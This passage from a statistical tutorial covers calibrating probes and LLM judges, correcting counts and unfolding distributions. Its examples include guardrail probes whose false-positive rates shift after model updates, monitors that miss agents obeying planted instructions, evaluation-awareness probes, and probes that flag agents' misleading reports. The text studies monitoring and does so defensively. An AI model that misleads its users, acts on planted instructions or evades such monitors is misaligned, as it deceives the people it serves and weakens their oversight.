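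The response may also depend on a variable other than the one being measured. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), an analysis for the ATLAS experiment at CERN, discusses the case where one observable biases the detector's response to another. Unfolding both together should remove that bias, but it doesn't help with variables that the detector cannot constrain. In a test on simulated data, for example, the unfolding could not recover the proportions of pions, kaons and protons among the particles.

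Researchers can record a prompt's format and measure separate columns of the response matrix for each format. On BBH, they could calibrate the prompts that begin with "Answer" separately from those that begin with "Make". They can't do this for a variable they have no record of, such as whether the model saw a benchmark question during training.

Better unfolding software does not correct a wrong response matrix. *Machine Learning-based Unfolding for Cross Section Measurements* (2025) notes that existing machine-learning methods assume a correct response function. If that function is wrong, they return the distribution that best fits the data under the wrong response. *A data-driven convergence criterion for iterative unfolding of smeared spectra* (2021) gives an example in which the assumed blur has a width of 0.5, the true width is 0.55, and a bias remains however long the algorithm runs.

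### Estimating a matrix with many bins

Counting works for three levels and 300 cases, but a finer matrix soon has too few cases per cell. *Response Matrix Estimation in Unfolding Differential Cross Sections* (Zhu, Marini and colleagues, 2025) compared counting with smoother estimators on a matrix of 40 true and 40 recorded bins, using 100,000 simulated events. Counting was unbiased but noisy in bins with few events. The other estimators first fit a smooth response function, then average it over each bin.

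One of them assumes that every readout equals an average for its true value plus noise, and that the noise may grow or shrink with the true value but always has the same shape. It takes three steps:

1. Fit a curve for the average readout at each true value.
2. Fit a second curve to the squared distances from the first, which gives the size of the noise.
3. Divide each distance by the noise size at that point, and pool the results to estimate the noise's shape.

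Pooling uses data from well-populated bins to improve the estimates in sparse ones. This method had the smallest errors in a simulation that satisfied its assumption that the noise has one shape. In a more realistic simulation, its results differed substantially from those of most other methods at low momentum, possibly because the assumption failed there. A smoother that adapted to the local density of events was more stable. For a probe that reads a continuous quantity, such as a birth year, it makes sense to try both methods and check whether the assumption holds.

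Zhu and colleagues also found that good unfolded spectra do not prove that the matrix is accurate. Without regularization, the noisy counted matrix gave better spectra than the true matrix, because random noise happened to make the counted matrix easier to invert. Once they added explicit regularization, the more accurate matrices generally did better.

### Checking that the instrument can detect anything

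Positive controls can show early on that building a full calibration set would be wasted work. Reblitz-Richardson used them to test a measure of how much of a direction in activation space lies within a subspace, in this case a three-dimensional one built from moral content. A low reading for the direction associated with refusing a request would suggest that refusal is unrelated to that content.

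The controls, which were directions already known to carry moral content, scored 0.40 to 0.47 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the token where the model is about to begin its answer. The threshold was 0.557, the score that 95% of random directions fell below when drawn with the same variances and correlations as the activations. Because even the controls did not reach this threshold, a low score for the refusal direction could not show that it lacked moral content.

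The activations at that token vary along too few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If n components have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is n. It was 14.7 at this token and between 40 and 63 where the model reads the text of the request. In a space of about 15 dimensions, any direction has a typical overlap of around √(3/14.7) = 0.45 with a three-dimensional subspace, which is about what the controls scored.

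A different fault appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where a single dimension held 59% of the variance. Most random directions therefore pointed nearly the same way, and the threshold rose to 0.92. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance is the remedy for this fault, but at the OLMo token it only lowered the threshold from 0.557 to 0.52. The options in the OLMo case are to measure at another token or use another instrument. Reblitz-Richardson found that directly comparing the refusal direction with the direction for moral judgments still worked at the OLMo token. All this evidence comes from one research program, and it is still largely unknown how often a low participation ratio would wrongly rule out a usable position.

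### Whether the response transfers

A matrix measured on a calibration set is valid elsewhere only if the probe responds the same way there. This assumption, the transfer of the response, can fail when the model or the inputs change.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes on the same prompts before and after a model update. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to an updated version of the model. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations of update and dataset, and fell by more than half in one.

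| Update | False positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | down by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The AUC barely moves because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts pass the threshold. Shire and Kim preregistered predictions for 63 cases. In 90.5% of them, changes in the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Eight of the ten large increases came from a group of mostly updates from a base model to an instruction-following one. That group also used a different input format, so the type of update may not be the reason.

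Part of the damage is easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target. This remeasures the response matrix's column for harmless prompts but does not restore the column for harmful ones. After the base-to-instruct update of Mistral-7B, the reset probe flagged 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update, and detecting that drop requires labelled harmful prompts.

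The same caution applies to the evaluation-awareness organism, because it is an updated version of the Qwen model its makers used to build the probes. A uniform shift in scores cannot explain the low AUCs, but a false positive rate measured on the organism might not hold for the original model.

Gao kept the same model but changed the tasks. On the benchmark with planted instructions, Gao set thresholds for a false alarm rate of at most 10%, but the rates on new tasks were 18.7% for a monitor that used activations and 20.0% for one that also used the text. If the calibration and test tasks came from the same distribution, the 18.7% result would have a probability of about 0.2%. Another monitor had an AUC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

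Transfer worked in some cases. In Gao's tests, activation monitors with a 10% limit on false alarms had rates of 2.0% on high-stakes prompts and 8.7% on refusals. Both rates are within the limit, but correcting a count with the intended 10% rate would subtract too many false positives, especially on high-stakes prompts.

The most direct check is to label some cases from the new setting and compare the columns. This requires many cases, because with only 100 in each setting, a drop in an entry from 0.60 to 0.48 is just 1.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

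*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) compares learned instruments to two thermometers that pass the same accuracy tests but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. Researchers can apply this idea to check probes without labels, by training several in equally acceptable ways and running them all on the new cases. If the probes agreed on the calibration set but disagree systematically there, at least one probe's response has changed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the responses are unchanged, because the same change in the model could shift all the probes together.

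### When the labels are wrong too

Ten mislabelled prompts can ruin a calibration set. When Shire and Kim put the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000 supposedly harmless ones, the reset threshold rose so far that the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. They chose those ten to do the most damage, but ordinary labelling errors also distort the matrix.

Imperfect labels can make a probe look worse or better than it is. Suppose a probe and a set of labels are each right 90% of the time, for positives and negatives alike, and half the cases are positive. The probe's sensitivity, measured against these labels, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% if its errors are independent of the labels' errors, and 100% if the errors are identical.

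Three imperfect measurements can reveal their own error rates if their errors are independent. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, build on this long-established result to help social scientists who label texts with language models. Let π be the prevalence, and let d be a measurement's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. If measurements a and b make independent errors once the true value is given, they vary together only because both follow the truth:

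cov(a, b) = π(1 − π) dₐ d_b

With a third measurement c, the unknown d_b and d_c cancel:

cov(a, b) × cov(a, c) / cov(b, c) = π(1 − π) dₐ²

The pattern of all three together then determines π, and the average of each measurement separates its sensitivity from its false positive rate. Three yes-or-no measurements give seven independent frequencies, exactly enough to solve for the seven unknowns (one prevalence, three sensitivities and three false positive rates). Two measurements are too few because they give only three frequencies for five unknowns. Researchers must also assume that at least one measurement is better than chance, because swapping "present" and "absent" would fit the data equally well.

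The method gives wrong estimates when measurements share errors, because it attributes all agreement to accuracy. For example, if measurements a, b and c each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, half the cases are positive, and the errors are independent, each pair has a covariance of 0.09. If some of the same prompts cause errors in both a and b, the covariance of that pair might rise to 0.135. The formula then gives a and b a sensitivity of 87% and c a sensitivity of 74%, so c looks the worst although all three are equally good.

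The data would not reveal this, because a model with seven unknowns can fit seven frequencies exactly. Four measurements give fifteen frequencies and nine unknowns, which leaves six constraints to test. Passing the test doesn't prove independence. Egami and Shin advise choosing measurements that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as models from different families and human annotators who cannot see the models' answers. Their method also lets error rates vary with recorded features such as text length, so shared errors are not a problem if those features explain them.

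In a simulation built to satisfy the independence assumption, Egami and Shin's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for intervals based on a majority vote of the same three labels. On real complaints to Chinese officials, where nobody knew whether the assumption held, their intervals did so 86.2% of the time. A method that used expert labels for 500 of the 1,412 complaints reached 98.1%. These results suggest how much a moderate failure of independence can reduce coverage, although they concern estimates in a later regression and not the response matrix. When independence is doubtful, Egami and Shin recommend getting reliable labels for even a small random sample.

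Independence would be hard to defend for evaluation awareness. A researcher might combine a judge that reads the model's reasoning, the model's answer when asked afterwards, and a probe, but an obvious exam format could make all three positive even if the model didn't recognize a test while it worked. Six of the ten probes tested on the organism were trained on a judge's labels, so they may well reproduce the judge's mistakes.

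## Correcting a count from a yes-or-no probe

The response matrix of a yes-or-no probe is determined by two numbers, its sensitivity t and its false positive rate f. A researcher who has measured both on a calibration set can estimate the number of true cases in a population from the number the probe flags.

Such counts can be used to monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and then report back to the user. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, label agent transcripts in which the report misleads the user. They replay the transcripts through an open-weight model and train probes on its activations to detect false claims, concealment and evasive wording. Suppose a company runs a probe like this on 10,000 transcripts and it flags 800. The company can't conclude that 8% of the reports are misleading, because some of the 800 are false alarms and the probe has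 missed other misleading reports.

### From the flagged share to the prevalence

Let θ be the prevalence. The true cases make up a share θ of the population, and the probe flags a share t of them. It also flags a share f of the rest. The total flagged share p is therefore

p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

This is the folding equation with two bins and no separate background term. If there were no true cases, p would equal f. Replacing an ordinary case with a true one raises the probability of a flag from f to t, so the excess of p over f is θ times t − f. Solving for θ gives

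θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimate, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The same inversion works for more than two levels, usually with regularization.

In calibration, the company's probe flagged 160 of 200 misleading transcripts and 20 of 400 honest ones, so t is 0.80 and f is 0.05. The estimate is

θ = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

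The corrected prevalence is 4%, half the raw rate. This means that 400 of the 10,000 transcripts are misleading. The probe flags 320 of these and 480 of the 9,600 honest ones, for a total of 800.

As with the earlier classifier on news sentences, the raw rate is too high because true cases are rare. Misses and false positives cancel out when the prevalence θ equals f/(1 − t + f), which is 20% for this probe. Above that prevalence, the raw rate is too low. This crossover can be much higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its crossover is 75%, so the raw rate overstates the accuracy of any model that answers correctly less than 75% of the time.

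### How uncertain the estimate is

The values of p, t and f all come from finite samples. A small error in p changes the estimate by 1/(t − f) times that error. The corresponding factors are −(1 − θ)/(t − f) for f and −θ/(t − f) for t. The three samples are independent, so the variances add:

var(θ) = [var(p) + (1 − θ)² var(f) + θ² var(t)] / (t − f)²

Each variance on the right has the usual form for a proportion, such as f(1 − f)/400 for the false positive rate.

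| Source of error | Variance of the measured rate | Multiplied by | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share p, from 10,000 transcripts | 0.0000074 | 1 | 6% |
| False positive rate f, from 400 honest transcripts | 0.000119 | 0.92 | 93% |
| Sensitivity t, from 200 misleading transcripts | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 1% |

The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 6.8%. The probe's sensitivity is the least precisely measured of the three rates, but its uncertainty adds little to the standard error because sensitivity applies to only 4% of the transcripts. Running the probe on a million transcripts instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only from 1.45 to 1.40 points. Calibrating on 1,600 honest transcripts instead of 400 would reduce it to 0.8 points.

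Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels between the two columns. When the error rates are small, the best ratio of negatives to positives is roughly (1/p − 1) × √(f/(1 − t)). For this probe the ratio is 5.75, or 511 honest and 89 misleading transcripts out of 600. The standard error falls only to 1.31 points, so the company gains much more from extra honest transcripts than from a better split. The rule requires rough values of t and f, which Lee and colleagues estimate from a pilot of about ten cases of each kind.

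Their interval also adjusts for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration column. For the company's data, the interval runs from 0.8% to 6.6%. Both intervals cover only sampling error, which is one part of the total uncertainty.

### What one flag is worth

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged transcript is a true case is

tθ / p = 0.80 × 0.04 / 0.08 = 40%

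A reviewer who read all 800 flagged transcripts would expect to find 320 misleading ones. Another 80 would remain among the 9,200 that the probe did not flag.

In the calibration set, 160 of the 180 flagged transcripts were misleading, or 89%. That figure is so high only because the company built the set so that a third of its transcripts were misleading. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports how often one detector's flags were correct in pools of data with different shares of true cases. In two pools where true cases made up 82% and 100% of the data, an average of 95.5% of the flags were correct. In a third pool, where true cases made up 10.5%, only 18.3% were correct. Bayes' rule, with that pool's own prevalence and sensitivity, predicted 17.7%.

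The 40% is sensitive to the false positive rate. If f were 3%, the same 800 flags would imply that 65% of flagged transcripts are misleading, and if f were 7%, they would imply 14%. The company could measure this share directly by reading 100 randomly chosen flagged transcripts, with a standard error of about 5 points. It could then estimate the prevalence without f, as p times the measured share divided by t, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. This requires a reviewer who can tell from the transcript and tool records whether the report was misleading.

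### When only the prevalence changes

The correction assumes that the response transfers and only the prevalence changes. A stronger assumption, called label shift, guarantees this. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines label shift as a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The paper's example is a pandemic that makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Because the distribution within each class is unchanged, any fixed probe flags the same fraction of each class as before.

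Label shift differs from covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same probability of being a true case. Covariate shift generally changes t and f. For example, the *AgentDecept* probes score every token the agent writes and use the highest score as the transcript's score. A longer transcript has more chances to pass the threshold, so f would probably rise if the company's agents took on longer tasks, even if they were no less honest.

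If f is really 0.07 for the company's transcripts, the prevalence is (0.08 − 0.07)/(0.80 − 0.07), or 1.4%. An error of two percentage points in f has changed the answer by nearly a factor of three. You can't detect this error from the 10,000 readouts, because 800 flags fit a prevalence of 4% if f is 0.05 and 1.4% if f is 0.07.

Changes this large or larger do occur. For Gao's activation monitor, calibration put a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on the false alarm rate, but the rate on new tasks was 18.7%. If a probe with a sensitivity of 80% had the same shift in its false alarm rate, correcting with f = 8.9% would give a prevalence of about 14% in a population with no true cases.

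*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a larger change in the false alarm rate of a language-model judge that looks for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The judge flagged any note it scored below the maximum. It flagged between 2% and 10% of the clean notes made for testing, but 44% of real notes with no known omission. The false alarm rate also ranged from 30% to 71% across three note-writing products, so even an f measured on real notes from one product could be badly wrong for another.

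The probe's sensitivity, t, may not transfer either. Real examples of concealment and evasive wording were scarce in *AgentDecept*, so a language model wrote additional ones for training. Measuring t on invented dialogues would require assuming that the probe flags them as often as real ones.

The estimate also depends on who labelled the calibration cases. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a language model to classify Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the model labelled 23.3% of them as educational. The corrected share was 19.5% using the agreed reference labels, 12.7% using only the first annotator's labels and 24.0% using only the second's. More posts would not close the gap between the two annotators, because they disagree about what counts as educational.

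### Where the correction breaks down

Dividing by t − f magnifies every error in the numerator. If the company's probe had a sensitivity of 30% instead of 80%, the standard error at a prevalence of 4% with the same calibration set would be 4.3 percentage points, larger than the prevalence. If t equals f, the data contain no information about θ. Some of the evaluation-awareness probes discussed earlier are probably close to this limit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting t − f, known as Youden's J, with an interval before anyone relies on a corrected figure.

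The estimate is negative whenever the probe flags a smaller share of the population than f. If the company's probe had flagged 400 transcripts, the estimate would be −1.3% with a standard error of 1.5 points, which is compatible with any prevalence from zero to about 1.6%. Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. That makes sense for a single published figure, but averaging many such estimates gives a result that is too high, because negative estimates no longer offset the ones that are too high.

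Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had estimates close to this limit. They used a language-model judge to decide whether two criticisms of the same scientific paper made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so their f of 3.2% is based on only three errors. For criticisms by different human reviewers, the correction reduced the matching share from 6.0% to 3.4%, with an interval from 0 to 7.7%. For criticisms by different AI models, it changed the share only from 20.7% to 20.9%, because the judge's crossover happens to be about 20%. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human criticisms, and Kim and colleagues call it "plausible but untested" that the error rates apply to such pairs.

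Measuring a rare property requires an extremely low false positive rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to prohibited content. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once f exceeds a tenth of the measured prevalence. For the company's probe, f is more than six tenths of the flagged share.

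*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports selected by an initial filter. Such mentions occur in roughly one report in a thousand, but 78% of the selected reports are true cases, so the formula is stable on them. The correction can't restore cases that the filter missed.

When a detector flags nothing, p = 0, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero if f is zero and negative if f is positive. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an example from simulated conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and never used the language-model judge's quality scores. Among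 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate flagged none of them.

They conclude that a count of zero cannot put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. Human labels showing that the detector has high sensitivity would be enough. If a detector is known to catch 80% of true cases and flags none of 100, the prevalence is below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The ordering agent's gate has a sensitivity close to zero for these defects, so its count is uninformative.

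The study also considers a gate that flags 10% of cases and has a sensitivity of about 20%. The corrected prevalence is between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and on an assumed false positive rate of 0 to 5%. This range is only illustrative, partly because nobody had measured the false positive rate. The sensitivity and the flagged share also have to refer to the same unit, but the sensitivity was the share of recurring defect patterns caught, not of individual defective turns.

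### Labelling part of the population instead

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need t or f. It needs true labels for a random sample of the population being measured. The estimate is

θ = p − average of (readout − true value) over the labelled sample

where the readout is 1 for a flagged case and 0 otherwise, and the true value is 1 for a true case and 0 otherwise. Suppose the company labels 500 of its 10,000 transcripts at random and finds 20 misleading ones. The probe flagged 16 of these and 24 honest transcripts. It has therefore flagged 20 too many out of 500, or 4 points, and subtracting this from 8% gives 4%.

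The sample has to come from the population itself. In the original calibration set, the probe flagged 180 transcripts when 200 were misleading, so it flagged 3.3 points too few. Adding those 3.3 points to 8% would give 11.3%, nearly three times the right answer. Lee and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation. They fixed the judge's error rates and set the true accuracy at 50%, then varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate was not.

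A refinement called PPI++ starts from the share of true cases in the labelled sample and adds λ times a difference: the share flagged in the unlabelled cases minus the share flagged in the labelled cases. With λ = 0 the probe has no effect, and with λ = 1 the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The analyst chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate, and in this example the best λ is about 0.37.

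The table compares what the company could do with 600 labels, if t and f are the same everywhere.

| Cases labelled | Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 misleading and 400 honest, from elsewhere | Rogan-Gladen | 1.4 |
| 600 at random from the population | Rogan-Gladen | 1.3 |
| 600 at random from the population | Prediction-powered inference | 1.0 |
| 600 at random from the population | Count the true cases and ignore the probe | 0.8 |
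| 600 at random from the population | PPI++ | 0.7 |
| 300 flagged and 300 unflagged, from the population | Count the true cases in each group and weight by group size | 0.5 |

Ignoring the probe works better than two of the methods that use it. The probe misclassifies 5.6% of transcripts, while only 4% are misleading, so estimating the probe's net error is harder than estimating the prevalence directly. The method in the last row uses the probe only to choose which transcripts to label. Pinterest's system similarly samples high-risk content more often and then reweights the results.

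In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove part of this ordering for large samples. When the labelled cases are a random sample of the population, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference unless the classifier is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible. Lee and colleagues find that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can beat counting the labels only if the classifier is accurate enough. If it is equally accurate on true and other cases, that accuracy has to be above about 85%, and even then the advantage starts at prevalences near 50%.

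Labelling the population is therefore better wherever it is possible, and it also removes the need to assume that t and f transfer. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is for properties that can't be labelled in the population, such as evaluation awareness. It also suits a count repeated daily as the prevalence changes, because the same calibration set can be reused as long as the response transfers.

### Tests on language models used as judges

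The main tests of these methods were on language models that judge text, not on probes. The arithmetic is the same for a probe, but these results can't show whether a probe's t and f stay constant from one population to another.

In work first released in November 2025, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. They gave it 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases and repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy, while intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies. They also used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration, the intervals for six models' win rates were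 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. On this benchmark, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to improve on counting the human votes alone.

Chen and colleagues reached a less favourable result in January 2026, using three pairs of models from the same platform. Each pair had 414 to 494 human votes, and a random tenth of them served as labels. The judges were weak, with t − f between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate close to the intended 90% of the time. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing.

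Comparisons between two populations are less reliable than single estimates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two test conditions separately, with 48 calibration cases for each. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to show which rate was higher.

Sharing one calibration set between the populations saves labels, but it can reverse the result. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge had a t − f of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores and 33 points behind after correction with shared calibration, with an interval from −49 to −19. Calibrating each model separately gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points.

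Sharing calibration between models can mislead even when the difference in t − f is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in t − f included zero. With shared calibration, Gemma still came out 8.9 points behind after correction for one judge and 5.7 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Probes carry the same risk when researchers compare a model before and after an update, so they should measure both rates separately for each version.

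## Recovering a distribution of intensities by regularized inversion

The correction for a yes-or-no probe divides by t − f, so it works badly when this difference is small. Many properties come in degrees, so researchers may want to know how many cases show a property weakly and how many strongly. Inverting the response matrix of a graded probe involves several divisors instead of one, and the smallest usually dominates the error.

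### Why direct inversion fails

The three-level probe from the calibration example has a response matrix K with rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Suppose the property is absent in 600 of 1,000 cases, weak in 300 and strong in 100. The expected readout counts are then (460, 330, 210). These counts typically vary by about 16, 15 and 13, so chance could easily produce (450, 345, 205) instead. Multiplying those counts by the inverse of K gives an estimate of (520, 450, 30), which has 150 too many weak cases and 70 too few strong ones.

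We can see where the error comes from by writing each histogram as a sum of three patterns. K changes the size of each pattern but not its shape.

| Pattern | What it describes | K multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | The total number of cases | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1) | The balance between absent and strong | 0.5 |
| (1, −2, 1) | The two ends compared with the middle | 0.1 |

The multipliers are the eigenvalues of K. The observed readouts differ from the expected ones by (−10, 15, −5), which is −2.5 times the pattern (1, 0, −1) plus −7.5 times the pattern (1, −2, 1). Inversion divides each coefficient by its multiplier, so −2.5 becomes −5 and −7.5 becomes −75. Together they produce the error of (−80, 150, −70). For a total of 1,000 cases, the weak estimate is 3,000 less than ten times the number of weak readouts, so its standard error is 149.

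A matrix is ill-conditioned when its largest multiplier is far greater than its smallest. The ratio of the two is 10 here, but it grows quickly with the number of levels. Kuusela gives a ratio of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ for a simulated particle spectrum with 40 bins.

A researcher who needs only the average intensity can invert K directly, even though the inverted histogram looks wrong. If absent, weak and strong count as 0, 1 and 2, the true average in the example is 0.50. The raw readouts give 0.76, and the inverted ones give 0.51 with a standard error of 0.05. The unstable pattern doesn't affect the average because it moves equal numbers of cases up and down the scale.

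### Dropping the weakest pattern

In the expected readouts, the pattern (1, −2, 1) has a coefficient of 1.7, but that coefficient varies by about 7.4 by chance. The readouts therefore contain almost no information about this pattern. Leaving it out and inverting the other two gives about (578, 333, 88), which is close to the true (600, 300, 100).

For matrices that are not symmetric, or that have more readout bins than true levels, the same idea requires the singular value decomposition, K = USVᵀ. The columns of V are patterns of true counts, and the columns of U are the patterns of readouts they produce. The diagonal matrix S holds the multipliers, called singular values, which equal the eigenvalues in the three-level example.

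In *SVD Approach to Data Unfolding*, Höcker and Kartvelishvili explain how to decide which patterns to keep. They rescale the readouts so that every pattern's coefficient has a chance error of 1, then plot the coefficients' sizes. For a smooth spectrum, the coefficients fall steeply and then level off at about the size of the noise. In a test with 40 bins and 5,000 events, only about the first ten stood out from the noise. Keeping all 40 would have made the result oscillate with an amplitude of about 5,000. In the three-level example, the coefficient of (1, 0, −1) is ten times its chance error, and that of (1, −2, 1) is 0.8 times its chance error.

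The analyst can also use the plot to check the error estimates. If the coefficients beyond the cutoff vary by much more or less than 1, the assumed errors in the data are wrong, or possibly the response matrix is. Höcker and Kartvelishvili advise finding the reason before going further.

Their method multiplies each pattern's coefficient by s²/(s² + τ), where s is the pattern's singular value and τ is the square of the last significant singular value. Coefficients barely change when s is much larger than √τ, shrink almost to zero when it is much smaller, and are halved when the two are equal. This gradual transition avoids the ripples that a sharp cutoff can create.

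Dropping a pattern can erase real features of the distribution. A population of (200, 600, 200) has expected readouts of (320, 360, 320). Without the pattern (1, −2, 1), the inversion turns these into (333, 333, 333), which no longer shows that most cases are weak. This truncated estimate puts exactly a third of the cases at the weak level whatever the readouts are, so its calculated standard error there is zero, even though the estimate can be far from the truth.

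### Penalizing rough answers

Tikhonov regularization, named after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, reduces unstable patterns by penalizing implausible answers. It chooses the true counts λ that minimize

(y − Kλ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − Kλ) + δ‖Lλ‖²

Here y holds the observed readouts and C their variances, so the left-hand term measures how badly λ fits the data. The other term is the penalty. The matrix L calculates whatever the analyst considers implausible, and the strength δ sets how much that counts against the fit. A common choice for L is the second difference, λⱼ₋₁ − 2λⱼ + λⱼ₊₁, which is zero when neighbouring counts lie on a straight line. The solution has a closed form:

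λ̂ = (KᵀC⁻¹K + δLᵀL)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹y

When δ is zero and K is invertible, this is direct inversion. As δ grows, the second-difference penalty forces the histogram towards a straight line.

Three levels have only one second difference, so the penalty acts only on the pattern (1, −2, 1). If we weight the three readouts equally by replacing C with the identity matrix, the formula multiplies that pattern's inverted coefficient by 1/(1 + 600δ). The table shows the results for the noisy readouts from the first population and the exact expected readouts from the second.

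| δ | Truth (600, 300, 100), readouts (450, 345, 205) | Standard error of the weak count | Truth (200, 600, 200), readouts (320, 360, 320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (520, 450, 30) | 149 | (200, 600, 200) |
| 0.001 | (542, 406, 52) | 93 | (250, 500, 250) |
| 0.01 | (570, 350, 80) | 21 | (314, 371, 314) |
| 0.1 | (577, 335, 87) | 2 | (331, 338, 331) |

A larger δ improves the estimate for the first population but makes it much worse for the second. The two populations are hard to tell apart from the data, because a flat population of 1,000 would produce about 333 weak readouts, and the 360 expected from the second population is only 1.8 standard deviations higher.

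The penalty can favour something other than a straight line. Kuusela lists several common choices, including penalties on the overall size of the solution and on its distance from a simulated spectrum. Höcker and Kartvelishvili divide the solution by the simulated spectrum and penalize the curvature of the ratio. If the simulation is roughly right, the ratio varies less than the spectrum, so fewer patterns are needed to describe it. For a probe, a small labelled sample from the population could replace the simulation. Each penalty pulls the result towards a different answer wherever the data are weak.

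### Choosing the strength

A regularization strength that suits one dataset can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a researcher chooses δ = 0.01 with 1,000 cases and keeps it for 100,000 cases, of which 60,000 are weak and 20,000 are at each of the other levels. The estimate for the weak level will be about 37,100, with a standard error of only 220. Direct inversion would give 60,000 on average, with a standard error of about 1,500. The larger sample contained enough information to recover the unstable pattern, but the old δ suppressed it. For this reason, Kuusela warns physicists not to rely on software defaults and recommends choosing the strength with a criterion based on the data.

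The L-curve is one such criterion. The analyst unfolds with many values of δ and plots the logarithm of the misfit against the logarithm of the penalty term. Increasing a small δ makes the solution much smoother and barely worsens the fit, whereas increasing a large δ worsens the fit and hardly changes the solution. The curve is often L-shaped, and the analyst chooses the δ at its corner, where the curvature is greatest. *Measurement of muon (anti-)neutrino charged-current quasielastic-like cross section using off-axis NuMI beam* (2026), from the ICARUS neutrino experiment, uses this rule and obtains δ values of 0.0951 and 0.0710 for two groups of variables.

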